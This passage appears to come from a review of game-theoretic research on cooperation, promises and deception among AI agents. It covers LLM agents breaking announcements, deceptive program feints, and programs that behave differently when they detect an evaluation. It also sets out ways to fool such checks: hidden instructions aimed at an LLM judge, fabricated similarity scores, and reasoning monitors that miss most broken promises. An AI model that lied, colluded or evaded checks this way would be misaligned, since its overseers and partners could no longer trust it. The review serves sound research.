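|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten rounds. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, didn't help the lone Llama agent, whose payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

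Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to the models' incompatible interpretations of announcements. In their account, Llama treats them as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. This may explain part of Llama's losses to GPT, which broke 79% of its announcements in that group.

This explanation doesn't fit the Claude groups as well. The Claude agents in those groups broke only 14% of their announcements, so they mostly said openly that they would order the expensive dish. Judging by the payoffs, the lone Llama still ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds, compared with about a third among GPT agents. Its choices matched a Claude agent's announcement only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A simpler explanation is that Llama often cooperated whatever the others said or did. If it had ordered the cheap dish once and then copied the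 others, it would have averaged 1.62 points instead of 0.02.

The Claude agents also earned their partner's trust by being truthful, but this trust didn't help the partner. The lone Llama's average rating of them rose from 2.1 in the first five rounds to 3.3 in the last five, while the Llama continued to lose points to them.

In one case the result was reversed: two Llamas among three GPT agents averaged 4.38 points, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. The paper doesn't explain why. Large payoff gaps also aren't always a sign of exploitation. In the bar game, a lone Claude earned about 7.4 points more than the four Llamas, but the Llamas nearly always stayed at home, so Claude took nothing from them. It therefore makes sense to test each combination of models before deploying it, as Shi and colleagues recommend, and to check whose payoff falls as well as whose rises.

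### Promises that somebody else made

In a companion study from April 2026, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues used single rounds and assigned the models' announcements. They told each model what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for its action. They tested the possible combinations of announcements in the same six games, with groups of three to five players and nine models.

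The models broke 56.6% of these announcements. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B the lowest, at 29.4%.

Because the researchers assigned the announcements, the rate at which models broke them is hard to interpret as a measure of dishonesty. A model that ignored its announcements would break half of them in a game with two actions and five sixths in a game with six. That averages 67% across these games, and GPT-5 mini broke 66.7%. Most of the models broke fewer, so they gave the announcements at least a little weight.

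The study also sorted broken announcements by their effects, assuming that the other players kept theirs. It counted how often models took each kind of opportunity when it was available:

| Effect of breaking the announcement | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|
| Helps the agent without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the agent and harms the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group but not the agent | 27.7% |
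| Helps neither | 19.3% |

Models were about half as likely to break an announcement when doing so would harm the group. However, most of the opportunities to break an announcement harmfully came from two games, the diner's dilemma and public goods, so the difference may be partly due to those games.

GPT-5.1 then rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. In about half of them, the model that broke its announcement didn't mention it in its reasoning. In about one in six, it called its action a deception or reasoned strategically about the announcement. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have considered its promise without mentioning it. Still, a monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for talk of lying would miss most broken promises of this kind.

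### Threats, bluffs and betrayals

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied announcements in a game of conflict over shared resources. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini built up industry and military forces for up to 40 turns. They could attack neighbours to steal industrial capacity, and everyone lost if the shared biosphere ran out. The researchers also falsely told the agents that they could regenerate the biosphere.

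In most of the main runs, agents told their neighbours whom they would attack next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents then did. The two differed 44% of the time when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% when it permitted lying.

Most of the mismatches were bluffs, where an agent announced an attack but attacked no one, or diversions, where it attacked someone else. Permission doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations. Betrayals, where an agent promised peace and then attacked, made up only 0.4% to 2% of all declarations. Those declarations include announced attacks, so agents must have broken a higher share of their peace promises.

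Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch between what an agent announces and what it does as a lie, which probably overstates deception. An agent declares its target a turn in advance, and one that meant to attack may change its plan because the target has rearmed or because it has lost its own forces.

Declarations reduced the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out from 40% to 7%, but attacks rose slightly and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. Giving agents a record of how truthful their neighbours had been left the overall rate of mismatches about the same, but it made betrayals even rarer, and no run with such a record ended in extinction. The record seems to have discouraged betrayal, the most damaging kind of false announcement, but betrayals were already too rare for this to explain much of the improvement.

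### What the defences cost honest agents

Honest agents sometimes fail to do what they announced because a tool breaks or circumstances change. Suppose this happens to each agent in 5% of rounds of a long prisoner's dilemma. For several rules, the table shows how two honest agents would do if both followed the rule, and what happens when an agent following it meets a partner that always promises to cooperate and always defects. For simplicity, the last two columns leave out errors.

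| Rule | Two honest agents, each | Agent facing a liar | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every promise | 2.95 | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 2.86 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Tit-for-tat that excuses announced defections | 2.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Believe partners who keep at least 90% of promises | 2.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Believe promises backed by a deposit of 3 points | 2.95 | 3 | 2 |

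An agent can protect itself from lies by judging partners only by their actions, but it must then choose again between tit-for-tat, which punishes honest failures, and generosity, which lets a persistent liar gain an advantage.

An agent that knows in advance that it can't cooperate could say so. Its partner then defects too, both get 1 point, and the partner doesn't retaliate afterwards, though it still retaliates for any earlier defection. Agents can't profit from false announcements, because an announced defection earns 1 point instead of the 3 for mutual cooperation. The figure of 2.81 is for agents that foresee all their failures, and they also need a reason to announce them. A selfish agent with a generous partner would keep quiet, because it loses nothing on average from an unannounced failure, while its partner loses 3 points. If it gives a warning, each of them loses 2.

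Tracking how often a partner keeps its promises appears to have almost no downside in the table, but only because this liar never keeps any. A partner that broke exactly one promise in ten could exploit this rule, as it could any other fixed tolerance. A stricter limit would wrongly flag more honest agents. If promises fail as often as the declarations in the sustainability game, any limit strict enough to be useful would also flag honest partners.

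A tracker should also count only broken promises to cooperate. If it rewarded agents for doing whatever they announced, it would penalize Llama agents that announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and reward agents that truthfully announced they would defect.

Binding commitments change the payoffs. Suppose each agent puts up 3 points and forfeits them to its partner if it promises to cooperate and then defects. Breaking the promise gains at most 2 points and loses 3, so an agent does better by keeping it, even in a single round or in a last round that both players can foresee. The forfeited points also restore the victim's score from 0 to 3. In a round with k times the usual stakes, the deposit has to exceed 2k points.

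Honest agents may lose more than the table suggests. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that accidentally fails to cooperate still gains a defector's 2 extra points, which offset most of its lost deposit. If a failure brings no such gain, as with a broken tool, an agent with a 5% failure rate loses an average of 0.15 points a round in forfeited deposits. Someone must also hold the deposits, observe what each agent did and rule on disputes, and each wrong ruling against an honest agent takes 3 points from it. Shi and colleagues leave penalties for broken announcements to future work, so these figures show what deposits could achieve among agents that respond to incentives, though language models may respond differently.

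## Agents that read each other's strategies

An agent can make a promise credible by posting a deposit, which changes the payoffs, or by letting its partner read the rule that will decide whether it keeps the promise. Suppose two players each submit a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. Each program can then respond to what the other is going to do, so cooperation is possible even without a later round in which to retaliate.

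Game theorists call this an open-source game. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs where neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest program that cooperates conditionally by reading its partner's code compares that code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Two copies get 3 points each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1 point, so the pair of copies is a program equilibrium. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and trace it back to work from the 1980s.

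An unreadable program gains nothing against CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. But CliqueBot also defects against cooperative programs whose text differs from its own in any detail. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space is enough to cause defection, as is writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if the programs are the same, cooperate, else defect".

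Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. As far as Oesterheld remembers, the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

### Proving that the partner will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When FairBot meets itself, this seems circular, since each program is waiting for a proof about the other. A theorem in logic resolves it:

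1. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of X existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so X would be true.
2. The formal system that the programs use can itself prove this: if X is provable, then X is true.
3. Löb's theorem holds that whenever a system can prove such a statement about X, it can also prove X.
4. A proof of X therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

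Two FairBots still cooperate if their code is worded differently, or even written in different programming languages. A disguised defector can't get FairBot to cooperate, because a sound formal system can't prove the false statement that the defector will cooperate. If the opponent's code is too tangled to analyse, the proof search fails and FairBot defects.

That protection depends on what the program does when it finds no proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. DupocBot, a limited version of FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. The paper proves that DupocBot exploits CupodBot whatever the length limit. Any defector whose code is hard enough to analyse could also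 exploit CupodBot and collect 5 points.

An agent that defects by default fails to cooperate with some harmless partners. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. To cooperate with this program, DupocBot must prove that the program's own search for a proof will fail, and whether such a proof fits within the length limit depends on an open problem in logic. Honest agents therefore have a reason to keep their code simple.

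FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, earning 3 points when defecting would earn 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the partner would defect against a permanent defector. It cooperates with FairBot and itself, and no partner can exploit it.

### Running the partner's program

A program can also run its partner's code and copy the result. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2019) solved this by having each program cooperate outright with a small probability ε and simulate its partner the rest of the time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain that the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright. The other programs in the chain copy that move, so both players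 cooperate.

The chain has 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 5%. With three players, each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones. This is more than one if ε is below one half, so the number of simulations tends to keep growing.

Cooperating outright with probability ε is a form of generosity. At ε = 5%, a permanent defector averages 1.2 points against the simulating program, which averages 0.95. As with forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat, cooperating is the partner's best reply only if ε is at most one third.

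Scrambling a program's code doesn't affect this method, which uses only the program's behaviour. But a hostile program can run for so long that the simulation never finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) handles this by allowing a default, such as counting a program that never halts as a defector. A hostile program can also detect that it is in a simulation, cooperate there, and defect in the real game for 5 points, so the simulation has to look exactly like the real game to the program.

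### Cooperating with similar partners

Agents will seldom see all of a partner's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that see only one number, a noisy measure of how much their rules differ. Each agent cooperates if the number is no higher than its own limit. In the paper's main example, the number is the gap between the two agents' limits plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each agent. With limits of 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first agent cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

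If both limits are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one agent lowers its limit by a small amount d, it defects with probability 2d, because its limit has fallen and the measured difference has risen. Its partner sees only the larger difference and defects with probability d. In the paper's example, an agent gains 1 point by defecting and loses 3 when its partner defects. The agent that lowered its limit therefore gains 2d points and loses 3d on average, so it does better to keep its limit at 1.

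With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting on a cooperator gains 2 points, so the same change gains 4d and loses 3d, which makes full cooperation unstable under this measure. The highest shared limit that neither agent can gain by changing alone is 2/3. At that limit, each agent cooperates two thirds of the time and averages 2.56 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure can support any outcome that full transparency can, but they assume that the agents can trust it. An agent that looked identical to a cooperator while defecting would get 5 points. How it could do so depends on what the measure compares:

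- If it compares the text of programs, a defector can copy the partner's program and change only the word that sets the move.
- If it compares behaviour, a defector can act exactly like its partner in every other match.
- If it checks which language model each agent runs on, a defector can use the same model with different instructions.

A defector may not need a real measure of similarity to get others to cooperate. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a similarity score before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but GPT-4o, the oldest, nearly always defected. Six models went from always defecting at a score of 0% to always cooperating once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.

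Cooperating at a high score makes sense if the score is the probability that the partner will make the same choice. With a probability b, defecting is worth b + 5(1 − b) points if the partner otherwise cooperates, which is less than 3 when b is above one half. (This treats an agent's own choice as evidence about its partner's, which is controversial in decision theory.)

But the models' choices depended little on what the score measured. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to it even when the prompt attributed it to random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the score as noise but still cooperated about a quarter and two thirds of the time, respectively, when it was 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could be used to manipulate deployed agents.

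The models also overrated their similarity when they saw another model's answers and reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models almost always defected when similarity scores were based on how often their answers matched. When the models rated their similarity themselves, they achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperation. This suggests that a defector might win trust by imitating its partner's style of reasoning.

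### A tournament of strategies in plain language

A language model can interpret a strategy that no program could analyse. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used this ability to run a tournament between nine strategies, each written as a short text in ordinary English. In each round, one player, the dictator, either splits an endowment of 60 equally or keeps it. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' texts and decides which choice the dictator's text implies. Every strategy plays both roles against every other and against itself.

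Payoffs are the logarithm of 1 plus the amount received. Each player therefore gets 3.43 points from a split, while a dictator who takes everything gets 4.11 and leaves the other with nothing. These are the top three strategies and the bottom two:

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Times it shared (of 9) | Times others shared with it (of 9) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.055 |
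| Cooperation coalition | Share only with cooperators that don't share with the selfish | 3 | 7 | 59.005 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.651 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.076 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.432 |

(The counts include each strategy's round with itself.)

When Mirror meets itself, both sharing and taking are consistent with its text. The judge chose sharing, reasoning that the text describes a cooperative attitude. That choice depends on the judge, whereas FairBot's cooperation with itself follows from a theorem.

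Two other judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made the same decision as the first in 97.5% and 96.3% of the 81 cases, respectively. All five disagreements were over borderline questions, such as whether a strategy was too generous.

When the judge misreads a recipient's text as selfish, the recipient loses 3.43 points, about five times the 0.68 points a dictator loses by sharing by mistake. This gives cooperative authors a strong reason to write clearly.

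A selfish author has an equally strong reason to look cooperative. Under Glass's scoring formula, a strategy that always took would score 64.5 and win if all eight others treated it like Mirror. The design makes this hard because the judge applies the same text in both roles. A cheat would need a text, perhaps with hidden instructions, that the judge reads as "take" when it belongs to the dictator and as "would share" when it belongs to the recipient.

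None of the nine texts tried to mislead a judge. They state their rules openly, in about 500 words in total, and the tournament banned secret handshakes. The scores therefore show that conditional cooperation does well among honest texts, and the judges' agreement shows that honest texts are easy to interpret. Neither is evidence that a judge would resist a deceptive one, and three judges could easily fall for the same trick. Glass lists misrepresented strategies among the things the model leaves out.

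### Punishing or protecting the generous

As with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of conditional ones and make defection profitable. Two of the nine strategies address this in opposite ways. Cooperation coalition punishes unconditional cooperators because they benefit defectors, while chivalry protects them by punishing any agent that would exploit them.

The Chivalry and Cooperation coalition norms conflict even though both punish defectors. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, so Chivalry takes from Cooperation coalition. Cooperation coalition counts any strategy that won't share with it as selfish, so it takes from Chivalry. Each gets 4.11 points from their two rounds instead of the 6.87 they would get by sharing.

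An exploiter gains 0.68 points by taking from an unconditional cooperator, but each protector who responds withholds 3.43 points. The exploiter therefore has a net gain only if there are more than about five unconditional cooperators for every protector.

To see which norm would prevail, Glass simulated populations that shifted strongly towards higher-scoring strategies, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. About 80% of these populations ended with equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and almost no Generous players. In the other 20%, Chivalry made up 19% of the population and Generous 17%, alongside Mirror and two other cooperative strategies.

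The starting shares of the two rival norms predicted the outcome in 91% of cases. To win, Chivalry needed a starting share above about 10% of the population plus 1.3 times Cooperation coalition's share. If Cooperation coalition began with 10%, for example, Chivalry needed about 23%. Cooperation coalition has the advantage in a balanced population because it earns more at first and grows before Chivalry's retaliation can do much harm.

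Total welfare was only 0.3% lower under protection, so the conflict does more damage than either norm. Protecting the generous also did not make this population easy to invade. A lone Selfish player would average about 4.7 points per pairing, compared with 6.9 for the residents, and would outscore them only if unconditional cooperators made up more than 80% of the population. The result depends on large stakes, because with endowments below about 26 only the punishing norm could sustain itself.

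### Language models that read and write programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can tell cooperative programs from others. The models were given 239 strategies from the Axelrod library and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Programs that make random choices were harder to classify.

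Newer models would probably do better, but the disguise was also mild, because changing names leaves the logic intact. A determined defector would hide its intentions in the logic. A program that first defects in round 11 would count as cooperative in this test.

In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play ten-round matches, then rewrote them after seeing their partner's code and the results. Each pair did this ten times. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

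Only the deceptive agents often used feints, code that appeared designed mainly to mislead, but they didn't earn much more than their partners. The programs inspected their partners' code much less after the first set of matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied on the partner's moves, like variants of tit-for-tat. Once a partner has a record of past moves, that record may be easier to use than its code.

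Deception earned low returns, which is encouraging, but it didn't disappear. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate evolution in the prisoner's dilemma, a population of deceptive agents was stable, and so was a population of cooperative ones.

### When the visible text is not the rule that runs

One objection to all these schemes is that an agent can show one rule and follow another. A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues supports this objection. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but makes whatever move the player wants, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without transparency (leaving aside random choices between programs). In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection, because a cooperator could switch to an identical-looking defector and get 5 points instead of 3.

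Testing a partner's program doesn't avoid the problem if the program can recognise the tests. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to AI systems that behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

Agents can cooperate without complete transparency. In one set of simulations, agents received partial information about which of eight known programs their partner was running. Some agents cooperated only when they were at least 80% sure of a suitable partner. Among these agents, cooperation failed when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the partner's program, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 48%. Agents that demanded certainty needed full transparency. The exact figures depend on the eight programs, and real agents don't have a complete list of the programs they might meet.

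The objection therefore applies fully when an agent can change its rule without the others seeing. A neutral host can answer it by publishing each program and then running that same program. This is harder with a language-model agent, because its moves also depend on its weights and any instructions it hasn't disclosed, so publishing its prompt doesn't bind it to a strategy the way submitting a program does.

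More transparency isn't always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents whose job is to check one another, so cooperation between them would be collusion. A designer might want to limit what the agents can learn about each other there.

In a repeated game, an agent can also check the text against its partner's moves. A text without random choices specifies the partner's move after every possible history. If nobody makes errors, one unexpected move proves the text false, and an agent that defects from then on can't fall more than 5 points behind. A partner can weaken this check by publishing a rule with random choices, because many sequences of moves would then fit the text.

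## Changing partners, new identities and groups that favour their own

An agent has to know which partner it is dealing with, whether it reads that partner's code or watches its moves. Tit-for-tat can punish a defection only if the same two agents meet again. A defector can avoid punishment by moving on to a stranger and, if agents tell each other about past defections, by coming back under a new name.

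### Leaving before the punishment arrives

Suppose an agent defects against a tit-for-tat player, collects 5 points and leaves before the next round. If it can find a new tit-for-tat player every round, it averages 5 points a round, while an agent that stays and cooperates averages 3. A high continuation probability doesn't deter the defector, because the next partner is worth as much to it as the one it left.

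The time the defector loses between partners can deter it. The table shows its average payoff if it defects until its partner retaliates, then leaves and earns nothing while it looks for another.

| Rounds spent looking | 1 unpunished defection (tit-for-tat) | 2 (tit-for-two-tats) | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 3 |

Defecting and then leaving for a new partner beats cooperating when the number of unpunished rounds is more than one and a half times the number spent searching. A single round of searching therefore protects tit-for-tat but not tit-for-two-tats. Champion's program, which cooperates unconditionally for ten moves, would still be worth exploiting if each search took six rounds.

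The defector may also earn something while it is alone. If it earns more than 1 point in one idle round, it again gains by leaving tit-for-tat after each defection. But if the victim of a permanent defector has no prospect of a new partner, it gains by leaving only if it earns more alone than the 1 point a round it gets by staying and defecting back. This may partly explain why Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, found that the option to leave helps cooperation only if the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low.

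Defectors who keep moving also make up a larger share of the agents looking for partners than of the whole population, because loyal pairs aren't looking. Suppose 10% of a population defects once and leaves, the rest play tit-for-tat with δ = 0.9, and anyone without a partner finds one immediately. The defectors then make up 41% of the agents looking for a partner in any round. They average 3.35 points, and the tit-for-tat players average 2.80. If higher-earning strategies spread, the defectors level off at about 24% of the population, where both groups average 2.61. Khodarinova and Webb's model can also settle into a stable mixture of defectors and conditional cooperators.

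Small populations offer some protection against defectors. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues point out in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* that a defector can move from partner to partner in a large population, but in a small one it soon runs out of agents it hasn't cheated and risks isolation.

### The price of a new name

A defector that keeps changing partners doesn't need a new name if its victims don't tell others what it did. Once they do, a single defection ruins its reputation, and it has to change its name, which is usually called *whitewashing*.

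A fee for each new name deters whitewashing if it exceeds the 2 points gained by defecting. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* reports that tit-for-tat is unstable against whitewashers unless identities cost enough. An honest agent pays only once, so a fee of 2 points is negligible over 1,000 rounds. But an agent created for a three-round task would lose 2 of its 9 points, so fees are a poor fit for systems that start a new agent for every job.

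The alternative is to distrust strangers. If established agents cooperate with newcomers more than half the time, a whitewasher averages over 3 points, just as a permanent defector does against an agent that forgives that often. To deter whitewashers, established agents therefore have to defect against honest newcomers at least half the time. The same study found this tradeoff in a reputation model, where distrusting strangers defeated whitewashers but lowered everyone's welfare.

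*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one round is enough. The newcomer cooperates while its partner defects, and afterwards everyone treats it as a member in good standing. A whitewasher that goes through this round, defects once and then starts again under a new identity gets 0 and 5, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get each round from mutual cooperation. Compared with mutual cooperation, the newcomer loses 3 points in the first round and its partner gains 2, so most of the newcomer's loss goes to the established agent. This gives established agents a reason to keep calling others newcomers.

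### Judging a stranger by a few past moves

Stable names are useful only if strangers can learn something from them. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) works out when a small sample of past behaviour is enough to sustain cooperation. In its model, each agent in an infinite population meets a random stranger every round and first sees k of that stranger's earlier moves, picked at random. Nearly all agents maximise their long-run payoff, but a tiny share of committed agents follow fixed rules regardless of payoff. At least one of those rules has some chance of cooperating and some chance of defecting, whatever the stranger's record shows.

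If agents see at least two moves and the payoffs are suitable, essentially one pattern of behaviour supports full cooperation:

- After seeing no defections, everyone cooperates.
- After seeing one defection, some agents defect and others cooperate.
- After seeing two or more, everyone defects.

The middle rule has to be mixed. If nobody reacted to a single defection, an agent could defect occasionally, and two of its defections would rarely appear in the same sample. If everybody reacted, defections would keep multiplying, because about k later partners see each move and each would defect in response.

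With the payoffs used so far, checking partners' records does not sustain cooperation. Defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so an agent that wants to defect occasionally should do so against partners with clean records, who are most likely to cooperate. A good record then earns no better treatment, and permanent defectors outscore all other agents. Heller and Mohlin prove that always defecting is the only equilibrium in games like this, provided the committed agents don't all behave exactly like everyone else.

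Lowering the sucker's payoff below −1 reverses the result. At −5, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 6 against a defector, so agents prefer to defect against partners with bad records. Suppose k is 2 and the committed agents toss coins. A third of the agents who show one defection are coin-tossers, so the chance that such a partner defects again is one in six. Defecting on that partner gains 2 × 5/6 + 6 × 1/6, or 2.67 points on average. Two later partners will see the move, and the agent loses 8 points for each one who defects in response. The gain and the loss balance when one sixth of agents defect after seeing a single defection.

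If everyone in a population is rational, a stranger's record doesn't help predict what they will do next, and earlier authors relied on this to build cooperative equilibria for every prisoner's dilemma. Adding even a few committed agents who toss coins makes records informative, and those equilibria collapse. Always defecting remains an equilibrium for any payoffs, so a population can get stuck defecting even when cooperation is possible.

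Seeing more doesn't always help, as the conditions for full cooperation show:

| What agents see of each past round | Condition | Met by 5, 3, 1, 0? |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's own move | T − R is less than P − S | No |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | T − R is less than half of R − S | No |
| Both sides' moves | T − R is less than half of R − S | No |
| The partner's move, but only against cooperators | None | Yes |

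The last system works because punishing a defector doesn't affect the punisher's record. A designer could therefore improve a review system by removing the part that records such punishments.

In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) are more optimistic about records based on both players' moves. In their model, such records can support any action that gives players more than they could secure alone. The findings probably differ because their records can include a verdict that is updated after each match, while Heller and Mohlin's agents see raw moves and have to judge for themselves whether a past defection was justified.

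### Language models with changing partners

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared ways of getting language models to cooperate. They used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game (one player invests and the other can share the returns) and the traveller's dilemma, where each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. They told each model to maximise its own points and added one of four mechanisms:

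- **Repetition.** The same players continue with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent rounds. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party move for them, according to a plan that everyone knows in advance.
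- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

In the last two cases, the models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The scores below are average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when all players defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate. For the last column, the researchers simulated users switching to the models that scored best.

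| Mechanism | Six models, equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Changing partners thus removed about half the benefit of repeated play, and fuller records made things worse, although they should help an agent tell justified defections from unjustified ones. Most models defected on 80 to 100% of the partners who had defected in the previous round. More surprisingly, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In a population like that, an agent would do better with a new name than with a good one. (Players without a record appeared only in the first round, so timing may explain some of this.)

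Earlier studies found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Tewolde and colleagues found that, without a mechanism such as repetition or mediation, modern models nearly always defected whether or not they reasoned. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most games. Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same with and without reasoning under repetition (0.63 and 0.65) and mediation (0.87 and 0.85). The more capable models made much better use of the mechanisms, while GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with a mediator.

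A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma can cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, even between strangers who will never meet again. Contracts work like the deposits described earlier. They had the highest average score, but the models' scores were very unequal, with 1.14 for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A score above 1 is more than a player gets from mutual cooperation, so Gemini gained some of its points through its partners' losses.

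The newest of these models date from 2025, and none was built to attack a mechanism. The scores therefore show how ordinary self-interested models behave with changing partners, and a model built to cheat might do more damage.

### Teams that sacrifice their members

Several agents working together can also defeat reciprocity. The Southampton programs described earlier won a 2004 tournament this way, recognising one another by an opening code. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, explain how their four teams of 28 programs worked.

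In the basic design, each team had one leader, and leaders and ordinary members opened with different fixed sequences of moves. Two ordinary members who recognised each other cooperated for the rest of the match. An ordinary member who recognised its leader let the leader exploit it in every round. Ordinary members defected against everybody else, so an outsider playing tit-for-tat scored only about 1 point per round against them. The four teams used two strategies for their leaders and two for their ordinary members. The winning leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders and scored 13% more than the best program from outside the teams.

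Errors make recognition harder. If one move in ten goes wrong, a fifteen-move sequence is error-free only 21% of the time. For a 2005 tournament, the team used an error-correcting code from communications engineering that can still identify the sequence with up to three wrong moves, which raises the chance of recognition to 94%.

In the researchers' own tests with 18 outside programs and a 10% error rate, a team of five produced the winner in 96% of tournaments. Its leader averaged 2.57 points, while an ordinary tit-for-tat entry averaged 2.10. Errors helped small teams because they disrupted the outsiders' cooperation, while team members ignored each other's slips. A team of three won 36% of tournaments without errors and 86% with them.

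Despite their sacrifice, ordinary members of the five-program team also outscored every outsider. They averaged 2.29, compared with 2.22 for the best outsider, because they gained more from one another than they gave their leader. Eliminating low scorers between rounds therefore didn't break up the team. When the organisers of a simulated tournament repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total so far, teams of three or more won every time.

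A team's code is its weak point, because an outsider who learned the leader's opening moves could collect 5 points a round from every ordinary member. Rogers and colleagues considered this very unlikely because each pair of programs met only once, but agents that meet repeatedly would have more chances to learn the opening.

### Self-recognition that nobody programmed

Groups like this can also arise by themselves. In their study of the Moran process, Knight and colleagues trained three finite-state machines, each to take over populations split evenly between it and an opponent. Two of them evolved recognition signals. The one described earlier opens with C, C, D, and the other plays C, D, D against itself before cooperating.

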